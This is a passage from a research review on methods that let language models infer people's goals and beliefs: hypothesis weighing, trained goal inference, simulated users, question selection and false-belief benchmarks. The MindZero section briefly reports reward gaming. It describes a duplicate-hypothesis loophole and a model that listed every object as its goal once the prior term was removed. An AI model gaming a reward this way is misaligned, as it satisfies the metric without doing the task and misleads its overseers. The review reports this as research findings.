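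Considering more of the person's behaviour didn't always help either. AutoToM did much worse when it used only the latest event, but it also lost accuracy when it used every event. If the likelihoods were correct, extra evidence should on average help or make no difference. But errors in estimated likelihoods multiply. If a language model overstates the odds in favour of one hypothesis by a factor of 1.5 at each of ten events, the final odds are wrong by a factor of about 58.

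### How much the weighing adds

Using GPT-4o, AutoToM answered 80.9% of questions correctly across five benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. The same program scored slightly higher, 82.7%, when researchers chose the mental states for each benchmark by hand. The biggest gain over GPT-4o alone was on MMToM-QA, which has two-choice questions about a person searching an apartment. The score there rose from 44.0% to 75.5%. An earlier program designed for MMToM-QA scored 76.7% on it but only 33.9% on another benchmark. AutoToM avoids this kind of failure by choosing the mental states afresh each time.

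ThoughtTracing's results were more mixed. On reworded stories about false beliefs, it raised GPT-4o's score from 59.5% to 76.0%, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning reached 67.0%. On the MMToM-QA questions about what the person wants, it lowered the scores of all four models that Kim and colleagues tested. GPT-4o fell from 39.8% to 37.8% and Llama 3.3 70B from 42.9% to 27.6%, where random guessing would score 50%.

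Scores that far below chance suggest a consistent mistake, and Kim and colleagues found one. When a person kept coming across the same object during a search, the models often inferred that the person was looking for it. But someone who wanted the wine glass would have picked it up the first time. Weighing four hypotheses can't fix this if the model proposing and judging them relies on a wrong assumption about how people search.

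Kim and colleagues also removed parts of the program to see how much each contributed. Removing the step that works out what the character could notice lowered GPT-4o's score on the reworded stories by 16.2 points. Giving all four hypotheses equal weight throughout lowered it by only 4.2 points, and made no difference on a benchmark of group conversations. Two other models had similar results, so most of ThoughtTracing's benefit on these two benchmarks seems to come from keeping track of who saw what. The weighting mattered more for one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, on the apartment questions, where removing it lowered the score by 9 points.

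In another variant, the model explicitly corrected its previous hypothesis at each step. This resembles the cycle of revision more closely, but it lowered the score in eight of nine comparisons. Kim and colleagues suggest that errors in the corrections may have accumulated.

Both programs still help newer models. In the MindZero study, Zhang and colleagues (several of whom also built AutoToM) tested them on all 600 apartment questions.

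| Correct answers on MMToM-QA | Model alone | With ThoughtTracing | With AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.3% | 44.3% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.8% | 54.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 68.0% | 76.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 67.2% | 72.3% | 80.2% |

Some of this benefit comes from the extra computation. GPT-5.2 reached 73.5% without either program when it could reason at length before answering, only 3 points less than with AutoToM. The programs can also lower accuracy. On questions about a simple grid world, Gemini-3-Flash fell from 68.0% to 64.0% with ThoughtTracing and to 47.0% with AutoToM, although the comparison isn't quite fair, since the programs received a text description while the model saw a picture when used without them.

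These questions are hard for people as well. On the MMToM-QA questions about goals, Gelpí and colleagues report 74.0% for people, 67.5% for their program using GPT-4, and 34.0% for GPT-4 alone. Although the program's total was close to that of the human participants, they made different mistakes. The program did better than people when the belief of the person in the question had changed during the search (80.4% against 65.0%), but worse when that person held a false belief (46.6% against 76.7%).

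### Training a model to weigh hypotheses itself

Repeated calls to a language model are slow. With Llama-3.1-8B, ThoughtTracing used about 44 times as much computation as the model alone, and AutoToM about 11 times as much. That is too slow for an assistant that has to help while someone is still working. MindZero therefore trains a small language model to weigh the hypotheses in a single step.

At each moment, the model sees what a person has done so far and writes several hypotheses about their goal, with a probability for each. Nobody tells it the true goal. It receives a reward according to this formula:

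R = Σ qᵢ × [log P(actions | mᵢ) + log P(mᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ × log qᵢ

The terms do different jobs:

- mᵢ is a hypothesis and qᵢ is the probability the model gives it. The sums run over all the hypotheses the model has written, and the qᵢ add up to 1.
- log P(actions | mᵢ) is the log of the likelihood. It rewards hypotheses that make the person's actions unsurprising.
- log P(mᵢ) is the log of the prior. It penalises goals that make little sense, such as putting an apple in the dishwasher.
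- −Σ qᵢ × log qᵢ is the entropy of the model's answer, which rewards it for spreading probability over several hypotheses.

Suppose someone has picked up a plate, and the model assigns probabilities to two goals, setting the table and loading the dishwasher. Each goal has a prior of 0.5. The likelihood of picking up a plate is 0.4 if the person is setting the table and 0.2 if they are loading the dishwasher. Bayes' rule therefore gives posterior probabilities of 0.67 for setting the table and 0.33 for loading the dishwasher.

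| Probabilities for table and dishwasher | Likelihood and prior terms | Entropy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | −1.61 | 0 | −1.61 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −1.96 | 0.69 | −1.26 |
| 0.67 and 0.33 | −1.84 | 0.64 | −1.20 |

The correct probabilities earn the highest reward. Without the entropy term, the model would earn the most reward by assigning all the probability to setting the table, even though the dishwasher is still quite likely. Training makes high-reward answers more common, so the model learns to approximate Bayes' rule without carrying out the calculation.

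The formula has a loophole if the model can list the same hypothesis twice. Two copies of "setting the table" at 0.5 each would score −0.92, higher than any answer in the table, so this kind of training has to exclude duplicates.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of each part in a simulated apartment, where a helper watches someone do a chore, guesses the goal and fetches things. They measured speedup, which is the time the person needs alone divided by the time needed with help, minus 1. A speedup of 19.1% means a chore that takes 119 steps alone takes about 100 with help.

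With Qwen3-4B, MindZero achieved a speedup of 19.1%, compared with 2.3% for the same model before training. Limiting it to a single hypothesis reduced the speedup to 10.3%, because the helper committed to one guess too early. Removing the entropy term reduced it to 5.2%. Removing the prior reduced it only to 17.0%, but let the model cheat by listing every possible object as part of the goal, so that anything the person picked up fit the hypothesis.

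In the apartment, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, supplied both the likelihoods and the priors during training. When it guessed the goals itself, the speedup was only 12.3%. It was evidently better at judging whether a goal explained someone's behaviour than at coming up with the goal.

The gain didn't appear with every model. MindZero reached only 4.3% with Llama-3.2-3B. That model couldn't write its hypotheses in the required format, so it was first trained on examples generated by another model. Zhang and colleagues think it learned to imitate the examples' poor quality as well as their format.

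### Helping someone whose goal is uncertain

In MindZero's grid world, an agent wants to put two of eight coloured objects next to each other, and a helper has to work out which of the 28 possible pairs the agent has in mind. MindZero produced speedups of 23.0% and 24.5% with two small models, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash produced none. Guesses from GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash kept changing, so the helper kept changing direction and never picked anything up before the task ended.

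An accuracy score can fail to reflect this problem. A helper that is right half the time but switches goals at every step may be less useful than one that decides slowly and then sticks to its choice. In the apartment, where guesses were steadier, the speedup was 9.4% with GPT-5.2 and 17.7% with Gemini-3-Flash.

The zeros are weaker evidence about whether the large models could infer the goal. MindZero's instructions said that the agent always goes to the nearer of its two objects first, and the large models didn't get this hint. They also had to answer without reasoning at length, because the helper had to act in real time. MindZero had also trained on 1,000 episodes in the same kind of grid.

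Twelve students then took the place of the simulated person in the apartment and completed four chores on a computer, alone and with different helpers. MindZero sped them up by 19.7% on average and Gemini-3-Flash by 23.4%. The untrained Qwen3-4B averaged a 2.6% speedup but slowed people down on two of the four chores.

The result with real people is close to the result in simulation, which is encouraging because MindZero had trained only on simulated behaviour. The difference between MindZero and Gemini-3-Flash was not statistically significant (p = 0.24), but this doesn't show that MindZero is as good. The reported standard errors of about 6 points reflect the spread across only four chores, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of several points.

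In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), a person and a robot arm built a structure together from nine coloured pieces. Each had a picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side, and neither could see the other's. For each picture the person might have, a language model predicted what the person would do, compared the prediction with what they had done, and updated the probability that the person had that picture. Ordinary code checked that the robot's moves were physically possible.

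Participants needed fewer steps with this robot than with a version that didn't infer their goal or with a robot trained by trial and error, and they trusted it more than the other two. But the study had only five participants, all graduate students, and trust ratings don't show whether the robot had guessed their goal correctly.

### Assigned goals and borrowed likelihoods

In the apartment and robot tasks, the experimenters knew the right answer because they had assigned the goals. This is a great advantage over studying ordinary users, whose goals nobody can look up, but it also makes the goals easier to infer. The apartment had only five types of chore, and anyone loading a dishwasher has to carry dishes to it. But someone who is annoyed with an assistant doesn't have to write anything in particular, and may also be hurried and embarrassed.

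The likelihoods are also easier to get right in these small worlds. In the grid world, a planning program supplied them during training. Another planning program controlled the simulated person, who took the shortest path except for random moves 15% of the time. The assumptions about behaviour were therefore close to correct by design. No comparable planner exists for conversation, so a program has to rely on a language model's estimates of what people would say.

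A language model's sense of these likelihoods may be good, because it has learned from an enormous amount of writing about people. But these experiments test the likelihoods only indirectly, by measuring correct answers, speed and trust. When ThoughtTracing labels an action "very likely (around 90%)", nobody has checked that about 90% of people in that state of mind would do it. The results from the twelve students are some evidence that a language model's likelihoods are good enough for household chores, but little evidence that the same model can accurately estimate how often an annoyed person writes "fine, whatever" and how often a tired one does.

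Using one language model for everything makes its mistakes harder to catch. A model that leaves out the right hypothesis may also misjudge what people in that state would do, and no other part of the program will detect the error. Bayes' rule also treats a stereotype like any other prior. Gelpí and colleagues warn that a language model may propose stereotyped hypotheses about people, which the calculation could then reinforce.

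### Training on users with known states of mind

Researchers can get conversations labelled with the user's state of mind by inventing the users. In *Mind2Dialogue*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini play people with a written background and a reason for seeking help. A hidden record tracks each user's mood, concerns, unresolved goals and trust in the assistant. At every turn, the program updates the record and uses it to write the user's next message. An assistant called the Oracle, also played by GPT-4o-mini, replies with full access to this record.

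Wang and colleagues then trained smaller models on these conversations, and on questions and answers about the users, without showing the models the record. The models learn to reply as an assistant would if it knew the user's state of mind. Unlike ThoughtTracing or MindZero, they don't have to state hypotheses or give them probabilities.

The models were tested on whether their replies respected preferences from earlier in a conversation, and on stories in which a character either sees or misses a change. A model got credit for a story only if it got both versions right.

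| Change after training, in percentage points | Replies that respect preferences | Predicting a character's belief | Predicting a character's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +33.4 | +13.0 | +7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +40.9 | +24.8 | +17.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | +26.6 | −8.2 | −7.0 |

OLMo became much better at respecting preferences but worse at predicting what characters believe and do. Wang and colleagues can't say why. OLMo's results show that an assistant can become more attentive to a user without getting better at reasoning about minds, so improvement in one is poor evidence of improvement in the other. The other two models improved from a low base. Qwen rose from 31.0% to 44.0% on beliefs, while GPT-5-mini scored 93.5% without this training.

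Training Llama on the conversations alone raised its score for respecting preferences from 24.5% to 66.0%, but raised its average on tests of mental-state reasoning only from 40.5% to 46.3%. Training it on the question-and-answer examples alone raised that average to 52.3% but did not improve its replies. Some of the improvement in reasoning may therefore come from practice at answering questions, although the two training sets also differed in size.

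An assistant trained on simulated users can learn to look back at what a user said earlier and act on it, which is useful with any user. But what it learns about how words relate to states of mind depends on GPT-4o-mini. Suppose 70 out of 100 simulated users who write "just give me the code" are in a hurry and 30 are annoyed, and the Oracle gives code to the first group and apologises to the second. The trained model gets the same words from both groups, so if nothing else in the conversation separates them, the best it can do is learn to give code 70% of the time and apologise 30% of the time. Those proportions will be wrong if most real users who write this are annoyed.

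Human reviewers approved 98% of a sample of 1,240 simulated conversations, but they were checking that each conversation was coherent and matched its hidden record. A conversation can pass that check even if no real person in that mood would write that way. Wang and colleagues describe the records as settings for the simulator, not measurements of anyone's mind. They haven't tested the trained models in long conversations with real users.

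A researcher could also ask a program to infer the user's mood and goals from the conversation, then check its guesses against the hidden record. High accuracy might still mean only that the program had learned GPT-4o-mini's habits, such as always making annoyed users write short sentences. Testing the program on users played by a different language model would expose some of these habits, but not those that language models share.

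## Learning about a user during conversation

*Mind2Dialogue* used invented users, so there was a record of what each one was thinking. An assistant talking with a real person has no such record, but it can check its guesses by comparing the person's replies with what it expected, or by asking.

### Learning from wrong predictions

In 2023 the company Plastic Labs tried this with users of Bloom, its free AI tutor. Leer, Trost and Voruganti (2023), in *Violation of Expectation via Metacognitive Prompting Reduces Theory of Mind Prediction Error*, describe a loop that ran in the background at every turn, with GPT-4 doing the reasoning:

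1. **Predict.** GPT-4 reasons about the user's state of mind, suggests what the user may say next, and lists what else would be useful to know.
2. **Revise.** The program uses that list to search its stored facts about the user, and GPT-4 revises the prediction.
3. **Compare.** When the real message arrives, GPT-4 describes how it differed from the prediction and why.
4. **Store.** GPT-4 turns the difference into one or more facts about the user, and the program saves any that are new.

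Suppose a tutoring program predicts that a student will ask for another exercise, but the student asks where the formula comes from. The program might record that this student wants reasons before practice and use that in its next prediction.

Users had 59 conversations (329 messages) with this version of Bloom and 55 conversations (637 messages) with a version that made predictions from the current conversation alone. GPT-4 then rated every prediction against the real message.

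| GPT-4's rating of the prediction | With stored facts | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Very accurate | 10.6% | 15.1% |
| Somewhat accurate | 23.7% | 12.1% |
| Neutral | 5.2% | 3.5% |
| Poor | 27.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrong | 33.1% | 42.7% |

Leer and colleagues counted the top two ratings as good and the bottom two as bad, and left out the neutral ones. By this count, 113 of the 312 predictions made with stored facts were good (36%), compared with 173 of the 615 made without them (28%). If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time (chi-square = 5.97).

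That percentage assumes that the 927 ratings are independent, but they come from only 114 conversations. Ratings from the same conversation can be correlated because, for example, a student who answers everything with "ok" is easy to predict throughout. With about eight rated messages per conversation, a correlation of roughly 0.08 would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

The extra steps also made Bloom slower, and conversations with that version averaged about 6 messages instead of 12. If early messages are easier to predict than later ones, shorter conversations would raise the share of good predictions even if the stored facts were useless.

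The whole improvement came from predictions rated "somewhat accurate", while "very accurate" ones became rarer. Revising the predictions may have made them vaguer, so they were more often partly right and less often exactly right. GPT-4 also rated its own predictions.

Even if the improvement is real, the experiment can't show that learning from surprises caused it. The new version of Bloom had access to stored facts and also got a second attempt at each prediction. A program that saved facts about the user without predicting anything might have done just as well.

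Finally, a tutor that asks "Ready for the next question?" can predict a "yes" without knowing whether the student is keen or bored.

### Predicting messages since 2023

*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much knowing a person's thoughts helps predict their messages. In the study, 1,058 people chatted with one of 20 models about tasks they chose, and privately noted why they sent a message or what they thought of a reply. Three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6) then predicted each person's next message. One of the other two models scored each prediction from 0 to 100 for similarity in meaning to the actual message.

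Given only the conversation, the three models averaged 21.6 and scored within a point of each other. With the users' notes, they averaged 30.6, and Claude Opus 4.6 improved the most, from 21.3 to 35.5. Some of this gain may come from notes that nearly reveal the next message, since a user who writes that a travel checklist is too generic will probably ask for something more specific.

A model scored only 30.6 even when given the person's own account of their thoughts. A wrong prediction is therefore weak evidence that a model has misread someone, because people in the same state of mind can write many different things. *Before You Say It* (2026) has a model predict the communicative intention behind a person's next remark, a task that depends less on wording.

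Training can also teach a model to predict a user's replies. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to draft an answer, predict the user's reply, and revise the draft if it predicted that the user would be dissatisfied. The user sees only the final draft. During training, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, played the user and gave the actual reply to every draft, including the discarded ones.

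| Word overlap between predicted and actual reply (0 to 100) | Maths | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training, but without learning to predict replies | 14.0 | 12.8 | 15.8 |
| Trained to predict replies as well | 19.7 | 43.8 | 35.8 |

The share of coding tests passed also rose, from 47.0% to 51.1%, and the simulated user had to send 8% fewer replies on coding and 17% fewer on writing. The difference in test scores is not much larger than its margin of error, but training on replies raised the score in all six of Zeng and colleagues' comparisons.

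These gains may not carry over to people, because some of the improvement in prediction probably comes from learning the simulated user's stock phrases. The rules for judging whether a predicted reply sounds satisfied are also based on phrases in the simulated user's replies. Unlike Bloom, this system doesn't build up a record of facts about each user. It learns how users tend to react to drafts, which is useful, but it doesn't learn what a particular user has in mind.

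### Asking instead of imagining

Zeng and colleagues point out that when an assistant lacks information only the user has, it can only guess the user's reply, so it should ask instead. Research on people supports this. In 25 experiments reported in 2018, the psychologists Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley found that imagining another person's perspective did not consistently help people judge what that person thought or felt. In the last experiment, talking to the other person did improve accuracy, because it provided new information.

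In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) tested how much a chatbot's questions matter for inferring a user's personality. They randomly assigned 566 people to GPT-4 chatbots with different instructions. Each person sent 15 messages and then filled in a 60-item personality questionnaire. GPT-4 rated the person's five main traits from the transcript, and the researchers correlated its ratings with the questionnaire.

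| Average correlation with self-report | User told to have a natural conversation | User told to use the chatbot as they normally would |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot told to get to know the user and assess their personality | 0.438 | 0.448 |
| Chatbot told to get to know the user | 0.248 | 0.188 |
| Chatbot told to be a helpful assistant | 0.126 | 0.109 |

The chatbot's behavior mattered much more than the user's. GPT-4 rated all the transcripts in the same way, so the differences must come from what the conversations revealed. With about 94 people in each group, the correlation for any single trait is uncertain by nearly 0.2 in either direction, so the averages across traits are more reliable.

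A chatbot assessing someone's extraversion may ask whether they enjoy parties, and the questionnaire then includes a similar question. Part of the 0.438 may therefore reflect people giving the same answer twice. That is a good reason to ask people directly, but it doesn't show much skill at inference. The experiment also measured lasting traits, not passing states of mind.

To learn about a user, a model needs to ask the right questions. *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used interviews in which 102 people answered the same five questions about their previous day and recent good and bad experiences. GPT-4o's ratings of their personality traits correlated with their self-reports at only −0.06 to 0.18. The fixed questions may not be the only reason, because the researchers also removed punctuation and common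 words from the transcripts, and their ten-item questionnaire measured each trait less reliably than a longer one would.

### Choosing what to ask

A good question is one whose answer depends on which hypothesis is true. Expected information gain measures this:

gain = H(answer) − Σ P(h) × H(answer | h)

H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty that AutoToM uses, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses h. H(answer) is how uncertain the assistant is about what the user will say. H(answer | h) is how uncertain it would be if it knew h was true. The difference is how much the answer should, on average, reduce the assistant's uncertainty about the hypotheses.

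Suppose an assistant thinks a user is equally likely to be annoyed or in a hurry, and is considering three questions.

| Question | Chance of "yes" if annoyed | Chance of "yes" if hurried | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the state were known | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have my answers been unhelpful? | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Do you prefer tea to coffee? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
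| Do you want the code to work? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The question about tea has the least predictable answer but reveals nothing about the user's mood.

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to choose questions. At each turn, a language model lists hypotheses, and the program discards any that contradict the user's earlier answers. The model then proposes several questions and estimates how likely each answer would be under each hypothesis. The program calculates the gain for every question and asks the one with the highest gain.

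They tested it on Twenty Questions, in which a player tries to identify something by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o identified 45 of 100 animals on its own and 93 with the program. It improved from 45 to 86 on celebrities and from 34 to 64 on objects. When GPT-4o saw the same candidate questions but chose one by its own judgement, it identified 70 animals, so much of the benefit came from the calculation.

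Identifying a person's tastes is harder than identifying an animal. In a second test, the program asked 200 simulated users five multiple-choice questions each about films and then recommended ten. Its recommendations got higher ratings than those of a model that chose its own questions, even when a different language model simulated the users. A version that picked the question with the most uncertain answer did no better than the model alone, which is consistent with the tea example.

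*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) reports a similar benefit for a shopping assistant. When a program explicitly weighed hypotheses about the customer, it asked more informative questions and was more likely to find the product the customer preferred.

The calculation still depends on the language model's estimates of how people would answer. The model can probably estimate quite accurately how people would answer when asked if a penguin can fly, but less accurately whether an annoyed user would admit to being annoyed.

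### Knowing when to stop

An assistant also has to decide when it has asked enough. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this by removing a known number of facts from problems in logic, maths, biology and medicine. They could then check whether a model had collected enough facts to settle the answer, whatever answer it gave. This matters because a model can guess correctly without asking anything. On an earlier medical test, one model got 60% to 70% of cases right using only the incomplete information it started with.

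The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash, almost always detected that something was missing from the logic problems. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number of missing facts more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model identified the right pair of facts more than 40% of the time, and models often stopped asking questions too soon.

A bad first question did little harm if the model followed it with a good one. Huang and colleagues compared games in which the model asked for a needed fact in its first question with games in which it did so only in its second. For 12 of 14 models, the success rates differed by no more than 5 percentage points.

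Training can improve a model's questions more easily than its decision about when to stop asking. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), models learned to ask simulated users for details missing from their requests. With a fixed number of questions, training added about 50 points to a score measuring how much of the missing information the models recovered. When the trained models could choose how many questions to ask, they asked fewer and missed some of the information.

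Users may sometimes want a model to stop asking questions early. In *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), 50 people saw messages that users had sent to a chatbot, each with a direct answer and two kinds of follow-up question as possible responses. They most often preferred the direct answer, though they were more open to questions when the user wanted advice on a dilemma. Zeng and colleagues also found that encouraging their model to ask more questions lowered the quality of its work on all three kinds of task.

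Participants in the study by Peters and colleagues, by contrast, found the inquisitive chatbots more natural and humanlike than the plain assistant. But they were paid to chat for 15 turns and may have had no other task to finish. Someone who urgently needs working code will probably be less patient with questions.

### Making use of the answers

A well-chosen question doesn't help if the model ignores the answer. Choudhury and colleagues found that GPT-4o often suggested possibilities its opponent had already ruled out, and did so more often as the game went on. When they removed the step that discards these suggestions, GPT-4o identified 25 animals instead of 93, fewer than it identified without the program. Huang and colleagues gave several models the same finished set of questions and answers from Twenty Questions, and the stronger models worked out the answer more often.

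*BayesBench* (2026) compared seven open models with the exact Bayesian calculation as evidence arrived over many turns. Larger models were better at inferring the type of user. But in a task about biased coins, they sometimes became far more certain than the evidence justified.

In a task about social situations, the models also favoured a simulated user more when they talked with the user than when they read the same evidence as observers. An assistant with this bias may be slow to conclude that its user has misunderstood something or is behaving badly.

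A longer conversation doesn't guarantee that a model will form a more accurate picture of the user. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tracked models' beliefs about an opponent over repeated rounds of a game, and found that the models' updates agreed less and less with Bayes' rule as the game continued.

### Looking for evidence against a hypothesis

People often test an idea by looking for cases that fit it. The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated this in 1960 by telling 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asking them to find it by proposing other sets of three. Someone who suspects the rule is "numbers that go up by two" may try 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24, and get a "yes" each time. But the rule was any three increasing numbers. Trying 1, 2, 3, which breaks the suspected rule and still gets a "yes", would reveal the mistake.

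In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models 80 games of this kind, with various hidden rules and up to 45 tests per game. The model stated its guess before every test, so the researchers could count how many tests contradicted the guess and how many fitted it. The table shows some of the results, including those for a prompt that told the model to take one property of its last test and try the opposite.

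| Model | Rules found | Contradicting tests for each fitting test | Rules found when told to try opposites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11% | 0.25 | 16% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 33% | 0.50 | 36% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 41% | 0.14 | 61% |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 0.36 | 59% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 73% | 0.66 | 78% |

All 11 models (counting three Qwen models twice, with and without reasoning) used more tests that fitted their guess than tests that didn't, with ratios of non-fitting to fitting tests from 0.14 to 0.72. In Wason's study, the average ratio was 1.79 for the six people who got the rule right on their first attempt and 0.24 for the others.

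Models that tested against their guess more often tended to find more rules. Reasoning before each turn also helped all three Qwen models find more rules, even though it made them less likely to test against their guess.

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked for two opposite rules at once. Across the six models that reasoned before answering, the two prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to about 56%. The average for the other five models rose from 19% to only 25% with the prompt to try opposites, and fell to 13% with the two-rule prompt.

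A test that fits the current guess can be useful. Suppose an assistant believes that a user prefers short answers, and the user has been happy with every short answer. If the user is actually happy with answers of any length, only a longer answer will reveal the mistake. But if the user wants short answers only about code, a short answer on another subject will reveal it. Jhaveri and colleagues note this objection, and chose mostly broad rules, for which the useful tests are those that contradict the guess.

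The number game also gives clear and truthful feedback, which users often don't. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in ten simulated settings with noisier results, including three about human judgement. In each, a model could run up to ten experiments, revising its theory as it went, and then had to predict new results.

In one of these settings, a simulated person chooses between money now and more money later. In the usual formula, a delayed reward is worth its amount divided by (1 + k × days), where k is higher for more impatient people. If k is either 0.01 or 0.04, $100 in 50 days is worth either $67 or $33 today. Offering $50 now would distinguish between the two values of k, because only the more impatient person would be likely to take it. Offering $10 would reveal very little, since both would probably wait.

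GPT-4o's predictions in this setting got worse as it ran more experiments, although in most settings they improved. Gandhi and colleagues think the model read too much into a few choices. Across the ten settings, models often did better when the instructions left out what the experiment was about. In some cases, a model that had been told the subject made a strong initial assumption and kept it even when the results contradicted it. An assistant with firm ideas about what users are like when they're annoyed could make the same mistake.

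The other two settings are closer to inferring a person's state of mind. In one, the model must learn how people judge a gambler's emotions, and in the other, how they decide whom a self-driving car should save. A statistical model simulates the participants, and a language model puts their responses into words. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which used BoxingGym to test a newer system, left out both settings on the grounds that they measure a language model's implicit preferences.

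## Tests with invented characters

Most tests of whether language models can reason about minds use invented characters rather than real or simulated users. A researcher writes a short story, decides what each character believes, wants or feels, and asks the model about it. Because the researcher has already decided this, they can mark every answer right or wrong. Most of the scores for ThoughtTracing and AutoToM come from questions of this kind.

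### One false-belief story

In a typical story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves for school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work. John comes home, not knowing what has happened. Where will he look for the cat?

The right answer is the basket. To reach it, a model has to distinguish where the cat is from where John last saw it, and use what he saw to predict what he will do. The test works only because John's belief is false. If Mark had left the cat alone, a model could answer "basket" by reporting where the cat was, without considering John. Psychologists devised stories like this to test children, who start to pass at around four, according to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025).

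Another version uses a misleading label. Sam finds a bag of popcorn marked "chocolate" and can't see inside. She should believe it contains chocolate.

### Early successes and small changes

The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave stories like these to a series of models. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new stories to keep the models from relying on ones in their training data. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. The older GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a probability of 98% in the story about John.

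Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered small details that should have changed GPT-3.5's answers. When the bag was made of clear plastic, the model still gave a 95% probability that Sam believed it held chocolate. When Sam couldn't read, the probability was 98%. The model also gave a 99% probability that Mark thought the cat was in the basket, though he had moved it out of the basket himself. In one case, an accidental double space changed the most likely answer.

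Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average score. Suppose a machine answers 100 simple multiplications correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is above 99%, but it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply.

The failures may have more to do with physical common sense than with beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered the clear-container story step by step. They concluded that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it.

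In 2024, Strachan and colleagues compared GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did badly at recognising a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without realising it, apparently because it avoided committing to a conclusion. LLaMA2 beat people on that test, but follow-up experiments suggested that it may have tended to answer that characters didn't know things, which is usually right in stories about a faux pas.

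### Scores of newer models

Newer models do well on the classic stories. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, and all four got full marks on stories like the one about John. The researchers also wrote new questions based on Ullman's changes. Claude scored 10 out of 14 on these when it reasoned before answering, and 7 when it didn't.

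No model fully solved the questions with transparent containers, or those in which an object sits on a container instead of inside it. In one question of the second kind, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes out, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" in its reasoning and predicted that Adu would look on the chest, although he could see the flower as soon as he came in. De Haan and colleagues think that solving these questions requires picturing the scene. The answer is also less clear than in the original story, since a person might well glance at the old place first.

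The ThoughtTracing results, which de Haan and colleagues reprint, show a more worrying pattern. OpenAI's o1-preview got 100% right on reworded false-belief stories, but only 36% on matching stories in which the character's belief was true. GPT-4o did the reverse, scoring 38.5% on false beliefs and 80.5% on true ones. If researchers test only false beliefs, a model that has learned to answer as if the character is mistaken will score very well.

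*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 8,513 items in Chinese and English, covering 46 kinds of task. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored above 80% overall. Average scores on older types of question cluster between 90% and 100%, so these questions can no longer distinguish between strong models. But the models did poorly on tasks about what another person perceives, the same weakness that the clear containers exposed. The median score on these tasks was about 20%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

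The newest models in these studies date from late 2025, so later ones may do better.

### Following a state as it changes

False-belief stories usually test understanding of a single moment. *Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DynToM, which tests whether models can follow a character's state of mind over time. Each of its 1,100 stories has five linked scenes. GPT-4-Turbo planned what the main character believes, feels, intends and does in each scene, and what causes the changes. It then wrote dialogue to match the plan, and human reviewers discarded weak plans and scenes.

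In one story, Angela is concerned because her friend Kevin is unhappy in his job. A month later Kevin dreads going to work, and Angela suggests some training courses. The question is whether her emotion has changed. The answer marked correct is that it went from concern to "growing concern and worried". The other options are that it didn't change and that it went from concern to sadness.

Ten graduate students answered 30% of the 78,100 questions and got 77.7% right. GPT-4o got 64.0%, and the ten models tested averaged 33.0%.

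| Correct answers | Naming a state: students | Naming a state: GPT-4o | Explaining change and influence: students | Explaining change and influence: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 83.8% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 44.5% |
| Emotion | 89.5% | 91.7% | 78.7% | 45.8% |
| Intention | 79.0% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 51.9% |
| Action | 76.7% | 95.1% | 76.3% | 55.6% |

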